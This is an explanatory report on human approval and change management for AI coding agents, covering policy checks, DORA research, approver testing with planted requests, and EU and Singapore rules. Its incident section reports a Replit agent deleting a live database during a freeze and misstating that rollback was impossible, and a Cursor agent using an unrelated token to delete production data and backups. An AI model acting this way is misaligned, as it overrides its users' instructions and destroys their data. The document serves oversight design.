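A person could easily miss the database line in a preview with 300 changes, but a program wouldn't. Terraform can export a saved plan in a form that other software can read, where each resource has a list of actions. The server's list contains `update`, while the database's contains `delete` and `create`. Larkfield could run this rule on every plan before anyone sees it:

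```
for each change in the plan:
    if the resource is a database
       and its actions include "delete":
        stop
```

The rule would stop the encryption plan regardless of the agent's reason for it. It would also stop a plan to retire a database that Larkfield no longer needs. In such a case, Larkfield could let a named person exempt that one saved plan instead of switching off the rule.

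The agent must not be able to edit the rule. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan to destroy a particular resource. But the setting is in the same files that the agent edits, and an agent trying to get past an error message might remove it. Larkfield should keep its rules separately and run them with an account that the agent can't use.

Checks need a default result for unknown values. If a rule requires database addresses to be private and an address appears as "(known after apply)", the check should count as failed until the harness can test the real address.

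These checks also cover only changes made through Terraform. An agent with a password for the hosting company could delete the database directly, without Terraform producing a plan.

### What outside approval boards achieved

DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has surveyed technology workers about how their companies release software. *Chapter 7: Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book *Accelerate*, describes the researchers' comparison of ways to approve changes. In one, a manager or board outside the team approved every production change. In others, only high-risk changes needed approval, or colleagues reviewed each other's work.

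Approval by an outside body correlated with longer waits, fewer releases and slower recovery from failures. It did not correlate with the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in production. *Accelerate* concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* draws on the programme's 2019 survey, which again found slower delivery and no evidence of fewer failures. It suggests that a board might even do harm, because when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which have more ways to go wrong. DORA says its data supported this explanation. It also suggests that board members are often too far from the work to understand what a change will do.

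The conclusion in *Accelerate* is stronger than a survey can support. Respondents report both their company's practices and its results, and they choose whether to take part. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board, and companies often add approvals after a failure. Either pattern could hide a real benefit, because the boards would be protecting the systems most likely to fail. The surveys do show that companies with outside boards didn't report fewer failures, despite the delays.

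A review of about a million changes at British banks and other financial firms, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, supports the same conclusion. It found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered. Some boards rejected nothing in all of 2019, according to a summary on sysdesign-wiki, a site of engineering notes. Like the high approval rate in Claude Code, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because teams may have dropped or repaired their worst proposals before the meeting. The review also found that firms with smaller and more frequent releases had higher success rates, which fits DORA's explanation.

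DORA still recommends approval, in the form of a colleague's review of each change during development. It also advises teams to run automated tests and to flag high-risk changes early so that they get more scrutiny. The board would coordinate teams and settle business questions, such as whether to accept a risk in order to launch sooner. The finding on boards is evidence against sending every agent change to a central committee, but not against per-call approval, because an agent's approver can be much closer to the work than a board is.

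### AI and the size of changes

DORA's newer surveys examine how AI use relates to these results. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of interviews. People who used more AI reported higher throughput and also more instability, meaning that more of their changes went wrong and needed repair. In 2024, AI use had been associated with lower throughput, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out, but it was associated with more instability in both years.

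The effects are modest. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement". The survey measures how much people use AI of any kind, so it doesn't isolate the effects of agents that change production systems.

In December 2025, DORA followed this up with a list of seven practices that affect how much a team gains from AI. One is working in small batches, because AI easily produces huge blocks of code that are hard to review and test (@IT, *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析*, 2026). *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarises the measured benefit of small batches as less friction and better product performance. Another practice on the list is version control, with frequent saves and a reliable way to return to an earlier version.

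Arithmetic shows part of the reason. If each change has an independent probability *p* of causing a failure, then for a batch of *k* changes,

chance that the batch fails = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* at 2%, a release of 20 changes has a 33% chance of containing at least one fault. Releasing the changes one at a time wouldn't prevent any of these faults, but each failure would have one possible cause instead of 20, and undoing the faulty change wouldn't also remove 19 good ones.

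Releasing in small batches conflicts with the aim of asking people for approval less often, since 20 releases could mean 20 requests. DORA addresses this by having automated tests do most of the checking. Larkfield could release small standard changes without asking and request approval only for the few that its rules classify as risky.

Data from LinearB, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, suggest that AI is making batches larger. LinearB studied 2.7 million pull requests. In an announcement carried by Business News This Week (*LinearB launches Agentic Studio*), it reports that AI-assisted requests were 2.6 times the size of others at the 75th percentile (the size that a quarter of requests exceed). Agents' requests waited more than five times as long for review.

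CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Citing CircleCI's data on 28 million runs, the consultancy Thoughtworks reports that activity rose by 59% in a year, while the success rate on main versions of code fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Many of these failures are faults that tests caught before release, so the figure doesn't mean that 29% of changes broke something for customers. Both companies sell products for the problem they describe. DORA, which belongs to Google Cloud and so also has a commercial interest, similarly warned in June 2026 that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026).

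### Three incidents in production

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

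Lemkin had repeated his instruction eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. He also hadn't realised that development work and the live app shared a single database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, so the missing practice was an approval step enforced by software.

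In the second case, in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption was brief and affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and it called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

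The two sides disagree about blame and scale but largely agree about the approval step. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that a second person would normally have approved such a change but did not in this case. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. It argues, reasonably, that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, which would be a reason to require a second reviewer for both people and agents.

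PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential failed. The agent searched for another, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. A single request removed the data and the backups that PocketOS could see, and Railway didn't require anyone to confirm it.

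In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Crane complains that Railway offered no tokens with limited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but admits that the token creation screen didn't make this option obvious. Either way, a token meant for managing domains could delete a database. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups.

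| Incident | What was missing | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | An enforced freeze and a separate live database | Separated the databases, improved restoring, announced a planning-only mode |
| Amazon | A second person's approval and narrower access | Made peer review mandatory for production access |
| PocketOS | A confirmation or delay for the deletion, and a token limited to domains | Railway delayed all deletions by 48 hours |

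Neither Lemkin nor Crane received a request to approve the deletion, so a better approval screen wouldn't have helped them. Both had written rules for the agent and relied on the model to follow them. SaaStr notes that even Replit's planning-only mode doesn't enforce a freeze, since the user has to stay in that mode. The three well-publicised cases show where an approval step can be missing, though not how often agents damage live systems.

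### Who counts as the second person

Regulators often require segregation of duties, which DORA describes as approval by somebody other than the author of a change. No single person then controls a change from start to finish. It isn't obvious how to apply this to an agent. If the agent counts as the author, the engineer who gave it the task can approve the result, and the company technically complies with the rule with only one person involved.

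The Amazon case suggests a stricter reading. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. That makes the operator the author of the agent's changes, so someone else has to approve them. This is safer because the person who gave the instruction already has an idea of what the agent is doing and may read the approval request with that in mind. Most approval prompts in agent products go to that person.

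A second review takes up a colleague's time, and reviewers at companies that use a lot of AI are already short of time. Larkfield should ask for one only for changes where a mistake would be permanent or very expensive, such as replacing the orders database. If nobody else in the office understands the change, the hosting company's support staff or an outside consultant could review the saved plan.

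### Releasing in stages

Engineers often release a change to a small share of users or servers first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. sysdesign-wiki lists such staged releases, along with fast rollback, among the practices that *Accelerate* links to good results. When an agent's change is released this way, people can observe its effect on a small scale instead of having to predict it from an approval screen.

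Suppose Larkfield's shop takes 200 orders a day and the agent's new checkout page loses every order. If all customers get the page, the shop loses 200 orders a day. If 5% get it, the shop loses about 10 a day. But a small first stage makes faults harder to find. If the page loses only one order in a hundred, a 5% release produces one failure every ten days on average, and Larkfield would probably extend the release before seeing one. Staging therefore works best for large services and obvious faults.

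The harness, not the agent, should decide whether a stage has succeeded, using a measure chosen in advance such as completed orders per visitor, because an agent working to finish its task might explain away a bad result.

Some changes can be made in stages. Larkfield's agent could move `www.larkfield.example` to the new server, let the harness test it and then move the main address. Deleting the mail record can't start with a 5% rollout. For deletions, a delay serves a similar purpose, because the data or record can be taken out of use some time before it is permanently deleted.

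### What rollback can restore

Version control keeps every earlier version of code, so rollback is easy for code but harder for data. If Terraform replaces the orders database and Larkfield then restores the old text files, Terraform will build another database without encryption, and that one will be empty too. Only a backup brings back the orders, and any orders placed since the backup are lost.

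The PocketOS case adds two requirements. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the backups, and the delay before a deletion becomes final must be longer than people take to notice it. Crane noticed within minutes, but his agent acted on a Friday afternoon. Under a 48-hour rule, a less visible deletion at that time would become permanent on Sunday, before an office that closes at weekends could react, so Larkfield would be safer with a week.

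People also need to know what they can restore without asking the agent. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, and he later recovered the data himself. An approval screen should base what it shows about reversibility on a tested procedure. If nobody has restored the orders database from its backup, the screen should show "not tested".

### Agents as authors of changes

Change management relies on people in ways that its written procedures rarely mention. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can ask the engineer who worked on it and will have to deal with the consequences.

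An agent's explanation of a change, like its explanation of a line of code, may not give the real reason for it. Crane presents his agent's explanation as a written confession that lists the rules the agent broke. That list is accurate, as anyone can confirm by comparing the rules with the command. The stated reason, that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, is plausible but can't be checked this way. A reviewer should therefore rely on the preview, the log and the original instruction, and treat the agent's explanation as a lead to verify.

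Abdelwahab names two more differences. An engineer knows that "production" and "test" mean different things even when the software treats them alike, while an agent may not. And a person who realises they've made a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. A harness can partly compensate by labelling live systems in every request and pausing the whole run after a failed production change.

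Agents' changes also often lack an owner. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* describes this as a central problem in LinearB's data. The best organisations merged only 79% of agents' change requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's, and weaker ones merged 37% of agents'. The harness could require a named person before opening a change request. That person would answer for the change, watch the release and decide whether to roll it back.

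The largest difference is that staff mostly follow the procedure because it is part of their job. An engineer who finds a colleague's token in a file knows not to use it to get around an approval, but PocketOS's agent used such a token during a routine task. A company that adopts change management for agents therefore has to make its services enforce rules that it could previously trust employees to follow. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself and for tokens limited to particular operations and environments. If Larkfield's hosting company had both, an agent that skipped the Terraform plan would still have to wait for a person before it could delete the orders.

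## Testing whether an approval step catches what it should

The incidents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS revealed missing controls only after the damage was done. A company with an approval step can look for weaknesses earlier by sending approvers requests they should refuse and counting how many they approve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says an evaluation of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, not just confirm that an approval button exists.

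Larkfield handles too few requests for such a test. Suppose instead that a larger fictional company, Brackwater, sells goods by mail order and uses an agent to settle complaints. Twelve employees approve its refunds and credits. In four weeks they answer 6,000 real requests from 1,500 complaints, plus 120 harmful ones that the company has planted. The assessment has five steps:

1. Engineers test the binding without any approvers. They approve a call, then change or repeat it, and check that the harness refuses to run it.
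2. Two people who know the refund rules label a random sample of real requests as legitimate or not, before they see how the approvers answered.
3. The company plants harmful requests among the real ones.
4. It computes the five measures below.
5. It shows the planted requests to other people under easier conditions, to find out why the approvers missed them.

The labels in step 2 need a fixed standard. Yan distinguished whether the task called for an action from whether the participant personally wanted the assistant to take it. An employee who dislikes generous refunds may refuse one that the rules allow, so Brackwater labels requests by its written rules.

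### Five measures

| Measure | How to compute it | Brackwater's result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Harmful requests approved ÷ harmful requests shown | 72 ÷ 120 = 60% |
| Legitimate approval rate | Legitimate requests approved ÷ legitimate requests shown | 192 ÷ 198 = 97% |
| Comprehension | Correct answers ÷ questions about what an action would do | 61 ÷ 100 = 61% |
| Time per decision | Median time from the request appearing to the answer | 6 seconds |
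| Requests per task | Real requests ÷ complaints | 6,000 ÷ 1,500 = 4 |

The unsafe approval rate has to be measured with planted requests. Brackwater's labelled sample of 200 real requests contained only two that broke the rules, too few to estimate a rate.

To measure comprehension, the software shows the approver one question, such as who will receive the money, after each of 100 randomly chosen decisions. The question comes afterward so that it can't influence the decision, and it comes rarely because people who expect a quiz read more closely. The answers also help explain mistakes. An approver who thought a refund was going to the customer misread the screen, while one who knew it was going elsewhere and still approved it may not know the rules.

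### Why the two approval rates belong together

Someone who approves requests at random will approve the same share of harmful requests as legitimate ones, so the gap between the two approval rates shows how well approvers tell them apart. Brackwater's gap is 37 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found about the same gap when approvers saw a short description of the action, and a gap of 62 points when the display showed its consequences. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the gap was about zero for people who couldn't edit the plans.

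The gap doesn't take into account how common or how expensive each mistake is. Suppose that 1% of Brackwater's requests are harmful, that each harmful approval costs $200, and that each wrongly refused request costs $5 in staff time. The company is considering a stricter screen that would halve the unsafe approval rate but lead people to refuse more legitimate requests. For every 1,000 requests:

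| | Current screen | Stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 97% | 85% |
| Loss from harmful approvals | 6 × $200 = $1,200 | 3 × $200 = $600 |
| Loss from wrong refusals | 30 × $5 = $150 | 149 × $5 = $745 |
| Total | $1,350 | $1,345 |

The stricter screen saves the company almost nothing, although it would look like a great success in a report that gave only the unsafe approval rate. If a harmful approval cost $2,000, the stricter screen would be clearly better.

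### Planting harmless test requests

Airport security has the same difficulty, because screeners rarely see a real weapon. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives onto the images of passengers' bags. Many countries require airports to use it. Its purpose is to improve screeners' detection, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too much.

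*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a similar test for agents in banks and other financial firms. Reviewers receive proposals that contain a serious mistake, and the software blocks the action before it takes effect.

Anthropic replaced the text of a real prompt in its study environment. A company shouldn't do this in a live system, because a function that can make the screen differ from the call would defeat trusted rendering. Brackwater instead creates separate requests for a tool that does nothing. After answering, the approver sees on the screen that the request was a test and what was wrong with it.

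The tests must look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Approvers could just as easily tell that a refund for a customer number that doesn't exist was a test. Brackwater copies old complaints, replaces the customers' names and changes one fact in each. It also plants a few harmless requests that look odd, such as a large but correct refund, so that approvers can't pass the test by refusing everything unusual.

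How often to plant harmful test requests is a matter of judgement. Brackwater plants about one for every 50 real requests, so each approver gets one every two working days. More tests would show sooner whether approvers catch harmful requests, but approvers would begin to expect them and read more carefully than usual, as participants may have done in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues.

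Approvers should know that the company plants tests, but not when. Knowing this will probably make them more careful, so the measured rate may hold only while the testing continues. It might also lead someone to dismiss a real attack as another test. Approvers should therefore report every suspicious request in the same way, and the software should reveal a test as soon as someone reports it, so that nobody wastes time investigating it.

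Hsu and colleagues say that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. The uncertainty in individual scores supports their view. Each Brackwater employee received ten tests, so an individual's score has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. An employee who missed seven may be as careful as one who missed five. The company should publish the team's result and leave individual scores out of performance reviews.

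Planted requests suit employees better than consumers, who haven't agreed to them and could be badly frightened by a fake payment. A company that makes a consumer product should instead recruit volunteers for a separate study. A test covers only the kinds of harm its designers thought to plant. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

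### How many decisions a comparison needs

Brackwater's 60% comes from 120 planted requests, so its margin of error is about 9 points if the decisions are independent. That sample is large enough to show that the approval step has a serious problem, but comparing two similar screens takes far more data.

Suppose a designer wants to know whether one screen really has an unsafe approval rate of 24.2% and another 32.5%, the rates that Hossain and colleagues observed for their consequence display and the full log. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of harmful requests needed for each screen is

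*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.183 + 0.219) ÷ 0.083² ≈ 460.

Hossain and colleagues had 120 observations per display. Even if all of them had been independent, the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference this small. So its uncertain result doesn't mean that the consequence display fails to help.

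The test needs more than *n* decisions per screen because the same person's decisions tend to be alike. A careless participant, for example, may approve every harmful request. If each person judges *m* harmful requests and the correlation between the same person's decisions is *ρ*, the designer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With six requests per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so each screen needs about 920 decisions from 153 people, compared with the 20 people per display that Hossain and colleagues had.

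Large differences take far fewer decisions to detect. Telling 55% from 24.2% takes only 36 independent decisions per screen. A company with limited data should therefore test big changes, such as adding the user's instruction and the exact arguments, before comparing two ways of arranging the same facts.

A perfect score can also mislead, because approvers who refuse all 20 planted unsafe requests in a test could still approve as many as 14% of unsafe requests in the long run.

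### What logs and self-reports can show

A harness can log every answer without taking the approver's time. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, recommends tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Hsu and colleagues would also check whether the screen displayed the consequences and review the quality of a sample of decisions.

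Response times are most useful for showing that an approver can't have read a request. Brackwater's requests contain about 60 words, which take roughly 15 seconds to read, but half of the answers came within 6 seconds. A long response time is much weaker evidence that the approver did read the request, because they may have been on the phone.

Logs can also show how reviewers' behaviour changes over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests habituation more than well-founded trust. But *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation in the language of review comments and found no decline, although it did find a sign of habituation in reviewers' behaviour.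 A company that checks only the language of its reviewers' comments might therefore miss habituation.

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends that a second person look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. The run length that triggers this check has to suit the normal approval rate. A careful reviewer who approves 97% of requests has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 requests in a row, so a run of 50 would be no cause for concern at Brackwater.

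The log doesn't record which approvals were mistakes. An edit doesn't show that the approver checked the whole action, since someone who corrects the wording of an apology may not have looked at where the money is going. Even a record of careful checking can mislead. Dissanayake and colleagues found that their 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Sometimes participants had relevant evidence and misread it.

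The participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they caught varied a good deal. Yan's participants also felt in control under all three permission designs. Asking approvers how well they are doing is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

### Finding the fault at Brackwater

A manager who saw the 97% approval rate and the six-second answers would probably blame fatigue and reduce the number of requests. That can be the right remedy, but only if volume is the problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that sending them every risky action can be less safe than sending them fewer. This result comes from a model, not from a study of people.

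To find out, Brackwater repeats its test with two other groups of 12 colleagues. Each person judges ten of the planted requests and ten legitimate ones, with no other work to do. The first group sees the normal screen. The second also sees everything the harness has recorded about the complaint. The planted requests contain three kinds of mistake, with 40 of each:

- A refund is ten times the price of the order, and the screen shows both amounts.
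- A refund goes to a stranger's bank account, which the screen shows only as a number.
- The agent asks to "compensate the customer" and, after the approval, chooses a credit far above the company's limit.

The table shows how many of each the approvers allowed:

| Mistake | In daily work | Without other work | Without other work, full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund too large | 8 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
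| Wrong account | 33 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Credit chosen later | 31 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| All | 60% | 54% | 32% |

The volume of requests explains little of the unsafe approval rate. Giving people time and quiet lowered the rate by only six percentage points, which could be due to chance. The time and quiet may have helped with the oversized refunds, where the mistake was plainly visible.

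Approvers seem to have missed the wrong accounts because the display didn't show whose account it was. Even with plenty of time, they approved 32 of the 40 wrong accounts, but only 6 once they could see the account holder's name. The harness already had that name, so the remedy is to show it beside the customer's name and warn the approver if the two differ.

For the credits, the problem is that the person approved a plan before the amount was set, so even the full record didn't help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. Brackwater should either put a maximum amount in the plan and enforce it, or ask for approval of the credit itself.

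The engineers' test in step 1 found no fault in the binding. They changed the amount or recipient in 20 approved calls and tried to reuse 20 old approvals, and the harness rejected all 40. If it had run any of them, none of the five measures would have revealed the problem, because the approvers would have seen correct requests and answered them correctly.

Brackwater should plant a new set of requests after making the changes. If it used the old ones again, some approvers would remember them.

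### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it.

These duties don't apply yet. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

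The stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under it, but one that settles mail-order complaints probably wouldn't.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum unsafe approval rate. Hsu and colleagues also object that the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy, and they propose five. At the level for agents that need approval, a person approves every important action and sees exactly what it will affect. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent no longer qualifies for that level, whatever its settings, because in practice it is acting with more autonomy.

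Singapore's framework is more specific about approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version on 22 January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May. It offers guidance and recommends that organisations:

- require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and let users add limits of their own;
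- keep requests short and clear, and state the risk;
- ask for a written reason before a high-risk decision;
- train approvers to recognise common failures, and choose people with the expertise to judge the action;
- audit regularly whether the oversight still works;
- refuse actions by default when no approver is available.

Most of this advice agrees with the research, but the advice on short requests needs a qualification. IMDA advises against giving approvers long logs, yet in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer harmful actions when they saw the full log than when they saw a short description. A short request is an improvement only if it includes the fact that determines whether the action should be approved. The audit indicators IMDA suggests come from logs, so a company could follow them and still not know its unsafe approval rate. Planted requests would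 let the company measure that rate.

### When approval mainly moves the blame

Under IMDA's framework, organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Critics of human approval worry about holding the overseers accountable. If an employee approves a request that nobody could have understood, the approval lets the company blame the employee without making the customer any safer.

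According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people can attribute responsibility only if they can trace the system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. Such an approval does not meet this condition. Brackwater's approvers could have stopped the refunds to strangers' accounts with a button, but they had no way to understand where the money was going. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can see into the loop independently.

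Naming an approver gives a customer who has lost money somebody to ask about what happened. Approvers may also take more care when they have to answer for a decision, but extra care helps only with mistakes that a careful person could notice.

In Brackwater's second round of tests, colleagues who had time and no other work still approved 32 of the 40 refunds to the wrong account when using the normal screen. It would therefore be unfair to blame an employee who did the same on a busy afternoon. Whoever designed the screen is responsible. The same colleagues caught 37 of the 40 oversized refunds, so it is more reasonable to ask an employee why they approved an oversized refund, although the company also decided how much other work they had to do.

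Investigators can make this distinction later only if they know what the approver saw. The harness should therefore save the exact screen shown for each decision, how long the decision took, and how many requests the person had already answered that day.
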